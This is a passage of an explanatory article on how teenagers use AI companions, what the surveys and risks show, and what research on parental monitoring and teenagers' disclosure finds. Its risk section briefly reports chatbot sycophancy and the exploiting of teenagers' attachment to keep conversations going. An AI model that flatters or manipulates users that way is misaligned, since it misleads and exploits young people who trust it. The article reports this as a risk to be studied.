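# Designing AI companions for teenagers: autonomy, parental oversight and protection

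## What AI companions are and how teenagers use them

An AI companion is an AI system that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user, whether or not it was built for that purpose. Most companions run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. Teenagers (here, people aged 13 to 17) chat with companions about their day, act out stories with them and ask them for advice or comfort. Companies therefore have to decide what these products may do with a minor and how much of the conversation a parent may see. Research on families since 2000 suggests that parents know mostly what their children choose to tell them, which is relevant to the second decision.

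Some AI companions are apps built for relationships. Replika gives each user a companion to name and shape. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Character.AI users can customise characters' personalities and make the characters public for others to talk to. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant that teenagers use mostly for information and schoolwork, but they can start confiding in it without changing any settings. Snapchat's My AI is a chatbot inside a social app, so teenagers can talk to it in the same place they talk to friends.

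A rule that covered only purpose-built companion apps would miss much of what teenagers do with AI. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 9 to 17, 40% named ChatGPT as the AI tool they used most, and no relationship app was among the leading answers. The survey's list of examples didn't include a relationship app, which may have steered the replies. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) argues for judging a system by its behavior rather than its product type, since a general chatbot "can become a companion in private". Legislators have written their own definitions, which matter when a law bars minors from a product.

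### The features that matter

A persona is the name, character and manner of speaking that a product gives its chatbot, usually through written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can be as elaborate as a brooding vampire with a backstory or as slight as a few human-like cues. In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker count a breezy "Sure thing!" and the three bubbling dots that imitate typing as such cues.

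A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers have to add memory. The product stores facts or old messages and sends them to the model along with the new message, so that something a teenager mentioned on Monday can come up on Thursday. This makes the chatbot more useful and the relationship more convincing, but it also means the company keeps a record that other people may want to read.

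A chatbot replies within seconds at any hour, including when a teenager's friends are asleep or their parents are at work or in a bad mood.

Researchers call chatbots' tendency to agree with users and validate them "sycophancy", and it can be hard for users themselves to notice. Neugnot-Cerioli worries about its effect on development, because adolescents learn to repair friendships and revise their opinions partly through disagreement and embarrassment, and a companion that provides neither gives them less practice. She infers this from research on how adolescents learn from other people, and accepts that studies of chatbots' long-term effects lag behind the products.

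Persona, memory and agreeableness shape conversations that a teenager has started. An AI companion app can also start a conversation itself by sending a push notification, an alert that appears on the phone while the user is doing something else. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, asked teenagers how often a chatbot had sent them an unprompted message.

All of these are choices that a company can make differently for a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old.

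### How many teenagers use them, and for what

The headline figures for the United States range from 12% to 72%, depending on the survey and the question. The highest comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The Pew Research Center published lower figures in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), and the Digital Wellness Lab published its results in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026). The table compares these figures with those from Common Sense Media's 2026 survey.

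| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the questions | Social or emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, nationally representative; April–May 2025 | "AI companions", including ChatGPT or Claude used as companions | 33% of all teenagers for social interaction or relationships; 12% for emotional or mental health support |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, reached through parents in a standing research panel; September–October 2025 | Chatbots, purpose by purpose | 16% of all teenagers for casual conversation; 12% for emotional support or advice |
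| Bickham and colleagues | 1,010 aged 13–17 from an online survey network, all of them chatbot users; November–December 2025 | Chatbots, with a frequency for each purpose | About 30% of users "often" or "almost always" for companionship; about 30% to express feelings |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17; March 2026 | AI of any kind, with a frequency for each purpose | 37% of AI users have discussed feelings or personal problems |

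Robb and Mann found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. Respondents first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The examples included chatting about one's interests and role-playing with characters from a favourite show, and respondents were told to exclude homework helpers. When asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% of all teenagers chose "as a tool or program". Users' most common reasons for using them were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%).

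The Pew survey shows how much the figures depend on that definition. Courthouse News reports that 64% of teenagers in the survey used chatbots for any purpose, a smaller share than the 72% who had supposedly used companions, a narrower category, a few months earlier. The 72% is best read as a measure of exposure, and it gives little indication of how many teenagers have anything like a relationship with a chatbot.

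However, Robb and Mann and the Pew Research Center both found that 12% of all teenagers use AI for emotional support. This is the most reliable figure in this literature because different organisations reached it using different samples and questions.

Differences in sampling help explain why the later surveys report much higher figures. Bickham and colleagues excluded everyone who had never used a chatbot, which inflates every percentage relative to Pew's. Their respondents had also signed up to take surveys online and were not very representative of the country, with 4.4% attending private boarding schools and 10.3% homeschooled. Google sponsored the study and has paid its lead researcher for consulting, as the questionnaire disclosed to respondents.

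Common Sense Media's 37% also covers only AI users, but 86% of the sample used AI, so the share of all 9- to 17-year-olds would still be about 32%. The question's wording probably matters more. "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" covers a passing complaint about a teacher, which few teenagers would call emotional support, and the answer scale went down to less than once a month. Only 13% of AI users, or about 11% of the whole sample, discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly. So roughly one in nine young Americans does this regularly, and perhaps three times as many have done it at some point.

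Teenagers' social use of chatbots varies by country and by person. Using the same survey in each country, Bickham and colleagues found that about a third of chatbot users in Brazil frequently socialised with one, compared with about one in seven in France. Among American users, boys did so more than girls (39% against 24%). The gaps were widest between daily and less frequent users. In the United States, 51% of daily users agreed that they had "real emotional conversations" with their chatbot, compared with 21% of less frequent users, and 49% said they had developed a close relationship with it, compared with 17%. Common Sense Media found that 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Lonely teenagers may seek out chatbots, or heavy use may crowd out other company, and a survey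 taken at one moment cannot show which came first.

Most young people would still take a personal problem to another person before a chatbot. In the same survey, 56% of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among those who often felt lonely, 14% would go first to a chatbot. Robb and Mann asked about past behaviour instead of preference, and found that a third of companion users had at least once chosen a companion over a real person for something important or serious.

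### Risks and benefits

Radesky and colleagues name five risks. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) started from this list in *What Parents Can See*, their study of 1,628 Reddit posts about young people and AI companions.

- Data harvesting and loss of privacy. A quarter of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey had shared personal or private information, and Character.AI's terms in June 2025 gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use what people wrote.
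- Overtrust, or taking a fluent reply for a reliable one. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted companions' advice "quite a bit" or "completely", against 20% of older teenagers.
- Sexual interactions, including role-play that a product should never offer a minor.
- Attachment and manipulation. A teenager can grow fond of a chatbot, and a company can exploit the fondness to keep the conversation going.
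- Dependence and compulsive use. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey 42% of daily AI users said that a month without AI would be hard, though the question covered homework help as well as company; studies of teenage over-reliance look at the problem more closely.

The categories overlap. Berkane and colleagues could not reliably tell attachment from dependence in real posts, so they merged the two. They also added sycophancy and the displacement of human company as separate risks.

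They also found no list of benefits for this age group, so they built their own. Teenagers wrote about emotional support, useful advice, entertainment and creative play, conversation without judgement, practice at social skills, and sometimes a safer outlet for something they might otherwise have done. Emotional support came up in 27% of teenagers' posts and 5% of parents'. The parents' figure is based on only 139 posts, and parents who post online about a child's chatbot are probably already worried. However, surveys also suggest that companions have benefits. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users had applied a social skill in real life after practising it with a companion, and 12% valued being able to say things they would not tell friends or family. Of the American teenagers in Bickham and colleagues' survey who had acted on a chatbot's advice, 79% thought it had improved their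 situation.

These are teenagers' own judgements, and nobody knows how the same quarrels and bad moods would have turned out without the chatbot. But they are still evidence of what teenagers would lose if the chatbot disappeared. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *AI Chatbots* (2026) nonetheless advises parents that companions "are not safe tools for children".

### Three parties and five instruments

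Teenagers have a claim to some privacy because they are learning to run their own lives. Parents are responsible for their children and have a claim to know about danger. The company owes its young users a duty of care because it designs the product, profits from it and holds the full record of their conversations. These claims conflict in practice. Yu and colleagues showed real chats between young people and Character.AI characters to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk and wanted broad oversight, while the experts looked for patterns over time and preferred to alert someone only in a crisis.

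Companies and legislators have five main tools for settling such conflicts. Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age or age range, from asking for a birth date to checking an identity document. A teen mode is a set of rules for model behaviour and product features that applies to users the company treats as minors. A parental dashboard lets parents control some settings and read some reports once they have linked their account with a teenager's. Crisis escalation is the process of involving a crisis line, a human reviewer, a parent or the emergency services when a chat shows signs of serious danger. Exclusion keeps minors out of all or part of a product. For example, Character.AI banned open-ended chats for users under 18, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026).

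Most conversations with AI companions are nothing like the worst cases, where debate about them tends to start. A 14-year-old boy in France told Bickham and colleagues that he had asked a chatbot about a disagreement with a friend, and that it had advised him to "just talk to him". Berkane and colleagues think parents miss this kind of use most often, because it leaves no trace elsewhere and looks unremarkable in the chat itself.

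Suppose a 15-year-old is lying awake at half past eleven after a quarrel with her closest friend, who repeated something she had said in confidence. She opens ChatGPT, which she used that afternoon for chemistry homework, and types out what happened. ChatGPT replies sympathetically and suggests that she sleep on it and speak to the friend in the morning. She goes on writing for forty minutes, is unfair about the friend and harsh about her mother, and then falls asleep. Nothing she wrote suggests that she is in danger. Her parents do not know about the quarrel or the chat, though she may tell her mother about the quarrel when they are in the car on Saturday. The company has every word she wrote, and if the memory feature is on, ChatGPT may mention the friend by name the next time she asks for help with chemistry.

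## What parents know and where their knowledge comes from

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, separately measured how much Swedish parents kept watch on their teenagers and how much the teenagers told them, and found that telling accounted for more of what the parents knew. Before then, most researchers had assumed that parents who knew a lot about their teenagers had learned it by keeping watch. Stattin and Kerr pointed out that researchers could not use the usual questionnaires to distinguish a mother who noticed her daughter's quarrel with a friend from one whose daughter told her about it.

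### Monitoring and knowledge

Parental monitoring is what a parent does to find out about a child's activities, friends and whereabouts. Parental knowledge is what the parent knows about these things, whatever the source. Either can exist without the other. For example, a parent may ask every evening and hear only "fine", or may learn a lot without asking because the child volunteers it.

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers defined monitoring as something parents do. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall (2024), in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, quote a typical definition from 1998: "attention to and tracking of the child's whereabouts, activities, and adaptations". In theory, parents who found out that a child was misbehaving or keeping bad company could punish the behaviour or keep the child away from those friends. Many studies seemed to support this, since "well-monitored" teenagers committed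 fewer offences. *Introduction*, by Guilamo-Ramos, Jaccard and Dittus, summarises wider research also linking low monitoring to drug use, drinking, smoking and risky sex.

The belief spread well beyond universities. Prevention programmes trained parents to monitor their children more, and television advertisements used the line "It's 10 o'clock – Do you know where your children are?"

Like that slogan, most of the questions in the research were about what parents know. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, two of the early critics, describe the standard method. Researchers asked teenagers "How much do your parents REALLY know about" their activities and whereabouts, and treated a high score as a sign of good monitoring. This works only if parents who monitor find these things out and parents who don't monitor stay ignorant of them. Nobody had tested either assumption. Most of the studies also questioned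 families only once, and the researchers assumed that parents were influencing children and not the other way round.

The questionnaires, like later studies, also relied on teenagers' impressions of what their parents knew. A teenager who says her parents know where she goes at night may be wrong, and researchers can rarely check. Guilamo-Ramos and colleagues recall that experts at a 2004 workshop sponsored by the CDC, the US public health agency, largely agreed that monitoring differed from "perceived knowledge" and that researchers typically measured the latter.

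### Three sources of knowledge

Stattin and Kerr kept a scale for parental knowledge and added separate scales for three ways parents might get it. Lionetti, Keijsers and colleagues (2016) gave the questions to 1,071 Italian teenagers aged 13 to 18 and print the full set in *Evidence of Factorial Validity of Parental Knowledge, Control and Solicitation*. Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

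| Scale | What it is meant to measure | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Parental knowledge (9 items) | What parents know, whatever the source | "Do your parents know what you do during your free time?" |
| Disclosure (5 items) | The teenager's voluntary telling | "Do you spontaneously tell your parents about your friends" |
| Solicitation (5 items) | Parents' asking the child, or the child's friends | "How often do your parents ask you about what happened during your free time?" |
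| Behavioural control (6 items) | Rules that require the child to keep parents informed | "Must you have your parents' permission before you go out on weeknights?" |

Monitoring here means solicitation and behavioural control. In solicitation, parents ask for information and the teenager is free to give a vague answer. In behavioural control, teenagers have to give their parents information as a condition of going out. The term covers only rules about informing parents, not other rules such as a ban on piercings.

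None of the items covers parents searching a bedroom or reading a diary. Parents can learn a good deal that way, but doing so differs from asking a question or setting a curfew. The Swedish findings about "monitoring" are therefore about parents openly asking questions and setting rules their teenagers know about.

The scales also don't measure exactly what their names suggest. One solicitation item is about when parents last had time to sit down and listen, which reflects availability more than asking for information. Two disclosure items are about keeping secrets and are reverse-scored. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall object that only one of the five disclosure items measures whether the teenager is willing to tell. A boy who reports his plans to avoid being grounded could score quite high on "voluntary" disclosure.

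### The two Swedish studies of 2000

The first study covered 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. Stattin and Kerr used multiple regression, a method that estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with an outcome when the others stay the same. In simplified form, the model was:

*knowledge = a + b₁ × disclosure + b₂ × solicitation + b₃ × behavioural control + error*

Each *b* is how much higher parental knowledge tends to be when that source is one point higher and the other two are equal. Suppose two sets of parents ask equally often and set equally strict rules, but one teenager tells her parents more. If *b₁* is large, her parents will tend to know considerably more. If *b₂* is small, parents who ask more often will tend to know only slightly more than parents who are told as much and set equally strict rules.

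Disclosure was the main source of parents' knowledge and the source most closely linked to delinquency, which the researchers measured both broadly, as norm-breaking, and narrowly, as contact with the police. The same pattern appeared in teenagers' and parents' answers, among boys and girls, and whether or not the teenager was already causing problems. The agreement between parents and teenagers eases the concern that teenagers' answers were biased because they might like to think their parents depend on them for information. Some bias is still possible, since anyone who thinks the family gets on well may overstate both how much the teenager tells and how much the parents know.

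The pair's second study that year was larger, with 1,186 teenagers aged 14 and their parents, also in central Sweden. It went beyond delinquency to several measures of how well the teenagers were doing in general. Those whose parents knew more did better on many of these measures, and the teenagers' spontaneous disclosure again explained more of the link than parents' tracking did.

This study also asked teenagers whether they felt controlled. *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), a Swedish journal article summarising the result, reports that feeling controlled was associated with poor adjustment. Parents' control was associated with good adjustment only after the researchers accounted for this feeling statistically.

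An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one extra point of behavioural control directly improves adjustment by 0.2 but also raises a teenager's feeling of being controlled by 0.5. If each point of that feeling lowers adjustment by 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.5 × −0.4, or −0.2. The two effects cancel out, so a researcher who looks only at behavioural control and adjustment finds no connection. Comparing teenagers who feel equally controlled reveals the direct benefit of 0.2.

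If the relationship really works this way, the same curfew could help a teenager who accepts it and do nothing for one who resents it. But a single survey cannot establish that the rules caused the resentment, because teenagers who are already in trouble may resent rules that others barely notice.

Brown and Bakken (2010), who reviewed research on parents and teenagers' friendships, reported that active solicitation (asking for information) and control were associated with worse outcomes, which many researchers found counterintuitive. This could be because problems lead parents to ask more questions. A mother whose son came home drunk last weekend has good reason to ask more questions this weekend, so a survey would find more questions in families with more drinking even if the questions did no harm.

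### What follows from these results

The central finding is that disclosure statistically predicted parental knowledge more strongly than monitoring did. Knowing how much a teenager tells their parents gives a better estimate of how much the parents know than knowing how much the parents ask or require. Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) agree that most of what parents know comes from their children's disclosure, even though their paper, *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, is one of the strongest recent critiques.

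Disclosure does not necessarily keep teenagers out of trouble. A boy who spent Friday evening breaking into cars has more reason to keep quiet about it than a girl who spent it at the cinema. Lahey, Van Hulle and colleagues (2008) raised the possibility that the most delinquent teenagers disclose least because they have the most to hide. In that case openness would be a sign of good behaviour, not its cause, and persuading the boy to talk would not by itself stop him breaking into cars, though it might give his parents a chance to intervene.

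The results also don't show that monitoring is useless. Aks and colleagues went back to the second Swedish study and counted nine tests in which monitoring and adjustment remained linked even when parental knowledge was held constant. They take this as a sign that monitoring can work other than by gathering information. A teenager may behave differently because her parents could find out, even if they never do, or because their questions show that they care. That is plausible, but these nine results are weak evidence for it because the researchers had again questioned each family only once, so some of the links may reflect parents' responses to trouble.

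Stattin and Kerr concluded that close tracking is not the best advice to give parents, and that better advice would have to start from what leads children to disclose. Their data don't fully support the first conclusion. They had good reason to reject the earlier evidence for surveillance, because it had measured how much parents knew rather than how closely they tracked their children. But one survey of 14-year-olds could not show what would happen if parents watched them more or less closely.

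### Two families with the same score

Elin and Jonas are hypothetical 14-year-olds whose parents know equally well where they go, whom they see and how they are doing at school. The figures below are invented averages on the five-point scales.

| | Elin's family | Jonas's family |
|---|---|---|
| Parental knowledge | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Disclosure | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Solicitation | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Behavioural control | 2.4 | 4.6 |

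Elin comes home from a party on Friday and tells her father who was there, who left in tears and that somebody's brother had brought beer, though he had asked only whether she needed a lift. Jonas volunteers almost nothing. He must say where he is going and with whom before he can go out, and his mother chats to his friends in the kitchen and sometimes rings another parent to check his account.

A researcher before 2000 would have had only the first row and would have counted both teenagers as well monitored. If both stayed out of trouble, they would have added to the evidence that monitoring works. But Elin's parents barely monitor her. If most of the well-informed parents in a survey resemble hers, we can learn very little about the effect of checking from the link between parents' knowledge and good behaviour. An adviser who told Elin's father to ring round the other parents would be asking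 him to collect information he already has.

The two kinds of knowledge also tend to cover different things. Jonas's mother can find out what she thinks to ask about. She will probably know the address of the party, but probably won't know that he felt out of place there. Elin's father hears about things he would never have thought to ask about, but Elin decides what he hears. If she starts seeing a boy he would disapprove of, she can leave that out, and he may go on believing that he knows everything. A phone call from Jonas's mother could still uncover it.

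There is some evidence that parents respond to the source of what they know. *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* summarises the Swedish researchers' findings on parents' trust in their children. Knowing what their children did each day mattered more for parents' trust than knowing about past delinquency, and trust was most closely linked to what children themselves told their parents about their daily activities. So Elin's parents would probably trust her more than Jonas's parents trust him, despite the identical scores. The influence could again run both ways, because parents who trust a child are easier to talk to.

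The example doesn't show whether Jonas would be better off with less checking. The checking may keep him out of trouble. His mother may have started it after the police brought him home in the spring, or he may have stopped telling her things because she rang his friends' parents. The answers to a single questionnaire would look the same in all three cases.

### Following families over time

Researchers need to question the same families more than once to separate such explanations. Kerr, Stattin and Burk did this in a 2010 study. *Bortom föräldraskap* (Swedish for "Beyond parenting"; Kerr, 2005), the project record, describes the study's data and includes a final report on the later results. The wider project followed young people aged 10 to 18 in one Swedish municipality, along with their parents, over five years.

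Researchers can test whether monitoring affects delinquency and whether delinquency affects parents' behavior by measuring the same families repeatedly. If monitoring prevents delinquency, children whose parents monitor them more at the start should later be less delinquent than children who started at a similar level but were monitored less. If parents are responding to their children, delinquency at the start should predict a later change in what parents do.

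Kerr reports that more monitoring did not predict less delinquency over time. Across the project's studies, parents' behaviour looked more like a reaction to teenagers' problems than a cause of them. Aks and colleagues say the 2010 study also replicated and extended the earlier findings about disclosure.

This is better evidence than the surveys of 2000 because it shows the order of events, but it is not an experiment. Parents who sense trouble coming may start to monitor more before the trouble shows up in a questionnaire, which could hide a real benefit of monitoring. An average for a whole town can also hide a benefit to a minority of teenagers. The study also came from the same team that had proposed the reinterpretation. Later researchers have tested the finding with other families and methods.

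In a related study from 2008, Kerr and colleagues found that parents reacted more to bad behaviour at home than to delinquency, and that they tended to withdraw emotionally and make fewer attempts to monitor their child. Parents' angry outbursts and coldness predicted increases in delinquency, but low monitoring did not. Parents said they would take active steps to stop their child from drinking, but those whose children did drink tended to decide that drinking was less of a problem than they had thought.

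A survey of such families at one point in time would find little monitoring alongside a lot of delinquency, as the old theory predicted, even though the delinquency had come first. It would also find that some of the teenagers in the most trouble had the least informed parents, because these teenagers no longer told their parents what they were doing and their parents had stopped asking.

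## Whether the finding about disclosure holds up

The basic finding has held up well. Willoughby and Hamza (2011) questioned 2,941 North American students every year from grade 9 to grade 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) for *Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors, Adolescent Disclosure*. Students' disclosure, rather than parents' monitoring, predicted what parents knew.

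Arguments against surveillance that cite this finding usually also depend on three other claims: that monitoring can help only by informing parents, that parents cannot get a teenager to talk by asking questions or setting rules, and that snooping makes teenagers more secretive. Researchers have tested all three, with much less consistent results.

### Whether monitoring works only by informing parents

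If monitoring helps only by informing parents, Elin's father, whose daughter tells him nearly everything, would gain nothing by setting a curfew. Stattin and Kerr never directly argued that monitoring helps only in this way. Aks and colleagues think later researchers came to assume it without saying so, because they had learned to ask where parents' knowledge comes from and began to treat monitoring as just one of the sources.

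Published theories suggest that parents' questions and rules may work not only through deterrence and punishment but also by keeping the parents' standards in the teenager's mind when the parents aren't there. Aks and colleagues add that even false information could work. For example, a mother who wrongly suspects her son of drinking may set an earlier curfew, which removes a chance to misbehave that he would have taken later.

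To see whether any of this happens, researchers use mediation analysis, which splits the link between monitoring and an outcome into a part that runs through parental knowledge and a part that does not. It needs three estimates. *a* is how much knowledge rises with monitoring. *b* is how much the outcome changes with knowledge when monitoring stays the same. *c′* is how much the outcome changes with monitoring when knowledge stays the same. The share that runs through knowledge is then:

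*share = ab / (ab + c′)*

If knowledge were the only route, *c′* would be zero and the share would be 100%. Aks and colleagues searched for every study since 2000 that had done this calculation and found three. They concluded that knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of the effect of monitoring, so at least 66% came through other routes.

The best of the three is *Unpacking the Effect of Parental Monitoring on Early Adolescent Problem Behavior* (Lippold, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014). The researchers followed 780 sixth-graders in rural communities and measured monitoring in the autumn, parental knowledge the next spring and the children's behaviour two years after that, so the order of the measurements matches the order in the theory. For substance use, *a* was 0.29, *b* was −0.12 and *c′* was −0.20. The effect through knowledge is 0.29 × −0.12, or about −0.035, which is 15% of the total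 effect of −0.235. For delinquency the share was 34%, but the direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so knowledge could account for the whole effect.

The other two studies are much weaker. Criss, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Link Between Monitoring Behavior and Adolescent Adjustment*, studied 206 families with children aged 10 to 18, mostly from poor neighbourhoods, at a single point in time. None of their six tests found a reliable indirect effect through parents' knowledge. Parents' questions were almost unrelated to what parents knew, so the percentages that Aks and colleagues take from this study all concern "parental involvement". The lowest of these, 6%, also looks like a mistake. The estimates printed beside it (0.18, −0.36 and −0.10) give 39%, and with that correction the five percentages range from 8% to 39%.

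Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler wrote the best-known reply to Stattin and Kerr, *Parental Influences on Adolescent Problem Behavior* (2004). They used data on 3,998 American high-school students, 2,568 of whom they also analysed as a separate sample, and argued that parents affect behaviour in ways that don't depend on what they know. But among teenagers whose parents knew equally much, those whose parents monitored more used more alcohol and drugs, the opposite of what someone recommending monitoring would want to find.

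Aks and colleagues count this as evidence against the knowledge-only view, and strictly speaking it is, since something other than knowledge must connect monitoring with substance use. But it doesn't support the idea that monitoring protects teenagers in some other way. Parents who smell smoke on a jacket may start asking questions, and this is hard to rule out because Fletcher and colleagues measured monitoring and knowledge at the same time. Kiesner (2009) noted that their measure of monitoring resembled Stattin and Kerr's measure of solicitation.

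The much-quoted range rests on five calculations from two studies, one of which questioned each family only once. Lippold and colleagues' result for substance use is a counterexample to the knowledge-only view, but nobody yet knows how much of monitoring's effect comes through parents' knowledge. Lippold and colleagues also found that parents' efforts to monitor were more closely linked to mothers' knowledge in warmer families, so the same question may be more likely to get an answer in those families.

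### Teenagers who are doing well tell more

In almost every study, teenagers who disclose more also behave better, but this could happen in at least two ways even if disclosure has no benefit. One is confounding, where a third factor produces both. A cheerful, conscientious 15-year-old who likes her parents will probably tell them more and drink less, and she might drink just as little if she told them nothing. Lahey and colleagues raised the other possibility, reverse causation, in which teenagers in trouble say less because they have more to hide.

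There is decent evidence of reverse causation. Willoughby and Hamza found that problem behaviour and low parental knowledge each predicted the other later. *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, a study that followed young people over several years, reports that those who drank monthly went on to disclose less than those who did not drink. Over the next year, parents of teenagers who drank at least weekly also relaxed their control by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). This fits Kerr's finding that parents of teenagers in trouble tend to withdraw.

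Confounding is harder to pin down. Alexander, Freis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use*, cite earlier work in which teenagers' personalities explained most of the link between monitoring and substance use. They then looked at 670 American twins who were 14 to 17 when they joined. An app asked the twins about alcohol and cannabis roughly once a week, and every two months about what their parents knew, for up to two years. (Alexander and colleagues call this "parental monitoring", although the questions are the old ones about whether parents know where the teenager goes at night.)

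Twins with better-informed parents drank less and used less cannabis at the start of the study, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.24. Over time, however, changes in parents' knowledge were not reliably linked to changes in substance use. The estimates leaned in the expected direction but were also compatible with no link. This weakens the case that keeping parents informed keeps older teenagers from drinking or using cannabis.

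Because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, Alexander and colleagues could also test whether the same genes made teenagers both more open and less inclined to drink. They found no evidence of this, though their sample was too small to rule it out. Influences that both twins shared explained about two-thirds of the initial link between openness and alcohol. Those might include the parents' own efforts, but also the school and the neighbourhood.

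Studies can also deal with confounding by comparing a family with itself over time. A between-family effect is a difference between families. For example, teenagers who tell their parents more also steal less than other teenagers. A within-family effect is a change over time in one family. For example, a girl steals less than usual after a year in which she told her parents more than usual. Parents who want advice need within-family evidence. A mother deciding whether to ask more questions wants to know what will happen in her own family, and it doesn't help her much to learn that families where mothers ask a lot are happier.

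Researchers separate the two by dividing each score into parts:

*score = the average for everyone that year + the family's usual distance from that average + this year's departure from what is usual for the family*

They then test whether a departure in one thing predicts a later departure in another. The middle term absorbs everything about a family that stays the same, such as its neighbourhood or a child's stable temperament, so these can't distort the result. Changes in a family's circumstances or a child's life still can. For example, a girl who falls in with new friends in the spring may both talk less and steal more. Most of the long-term studies in this field used an older method, the cross-lagged panel model, which also follows families over time but leaves out the middle term, so its results mix differences between families with changes inside them.

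In *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019) used the newer method on 1,515 Swedish teenagers, whom they questioned at average ages of about 13, 14 and 16. When a teenager disclosed more than usual, delinquency was lower than usual the following year, by about 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra disclosure. Delinquency also predicted less disclosure a year later, though more weakly (0.06 to 0.10). So each seems to affect the other, and stable differences between well-behaved and badly behaved children cannot fully explain the link.

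Kapetanovic and colleagues got different results for monitoring when they compared families with each other and when they followed the same family over time. Parents who asked more questions than other parents had less delinquent children, but when parents asked more than they usually did, delinquency did not change. Children in strict families were no less delinquent than children in lenient ones, but when parents tightened their rules, delinquency fell slightly the next year (by about 0.06 standard deviations). This last result slightly favours monitoring and goes against Kerr's earlier finding that monitoring did not predict less delinquency. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not measure parental knowledge, so we can't tell whether the rules worked by informing parents or by keeping children at home.

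These results also call for caution. Most of the teenagers had done hardly anything wrong, with an average delinquency score close to 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 3, so the findings depend on a small minority. The teenagers who dropped out were also more delinquent and less open at the start. An earlier within-family study with 309 participants found that neither disclosure nor rules predicted later delinquency, perhaps because it was too small to detect effects of this size.

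### Whether parents can get teenagers to talk

Kapetanovic and colleagues also give the clearest evidence that asking helps. When parents asked more than usual, their teenagers told them more than usual a year later, by 0.16 to 0.17 standard deviations. When teenagers told more, their parents also asked more the following year, by 0.11 to 0.13. The researchers call this a reinforcing cycle. For example, a boy mentions a new band, his father asks about it the following week, and the boy then mentions the concert. The cycle can presumably weaken too, if the boy says nothing and his father stops asking.

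The effect is modest in practical terms. On scales from 1 to 3, one extra point of parental asking predicted only 0.14 of a point more disclosure a year later. The estimate for rules was almost exactly zero, so a stricter curfew may require a teenager to say where she is going without making her more inclined to talk.

Other studies support the finding about rules, but their results on parents' questions are mixed. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and report that rules had no effect on later disclosure in Swedish, Canadian and Northern European samples. Parents' questions predicted more disclosure among Canadian teenagers, and among Dutch teenagers only when mothers answered the survey. Most other long-term studies found no link between parents' questions and disclosure.

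Selçuk and colleagues studied 1,215 teenagers in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States, at ages 13, 15 and 16. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted how much teenagers later disclosed. The researchers had expected teenagers in more individualistic countries to resent these more, but found no difference between more and less individualistic countries.

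Then they reran the analysis without the two reverse-scored items about secrecy, and the answer to whether asking works changed. With only the remaining three questions, which were about voluntary telling, asking at 13 predicted more disclosure at 15 (by 0.11 standard deviations), and asking at 15 predicted more at 16 (by 0.09).

Teenagers may talk more when parents ask questions, yet keep just as many secrets. A father who asks about a party, for example, may hear more about the music but no more about the beer. If so, questions are more likely to help a parent stay close to a teenager than to uncover something dangerous. But this interpretation rests on a secondary check, and Selçuk and colleagues did not test secrecy as a separate outcome. Kapetanovic and colleagues also found their effect with a five-question version of the scale, so the secrecy items are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

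The timing may matter as much as the wording, since two years is a long time to wait for a question to have an effect. Selçuk and colleagues cite a diary study and a weekly questionnaire study in which teenagers told their parents more when the parents asked. The researchers' own analysis also didn't separate within-family from between-family effects.

Small groups are another problem. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* gives separate estimates for 12 cultural groups, from nearly the same list of places plus China. Asking at 13 clearly predicted disclosure at 15 in only two of them, Black and Latino families in the United States. But the estimate was positive in ten of the twelve, which looks more like a weak effect that small samples usually miss than no effect. Rules clearly predicted *less* disclosure in two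 groups, Black American and Colombian families, and clearly predicted more in none.

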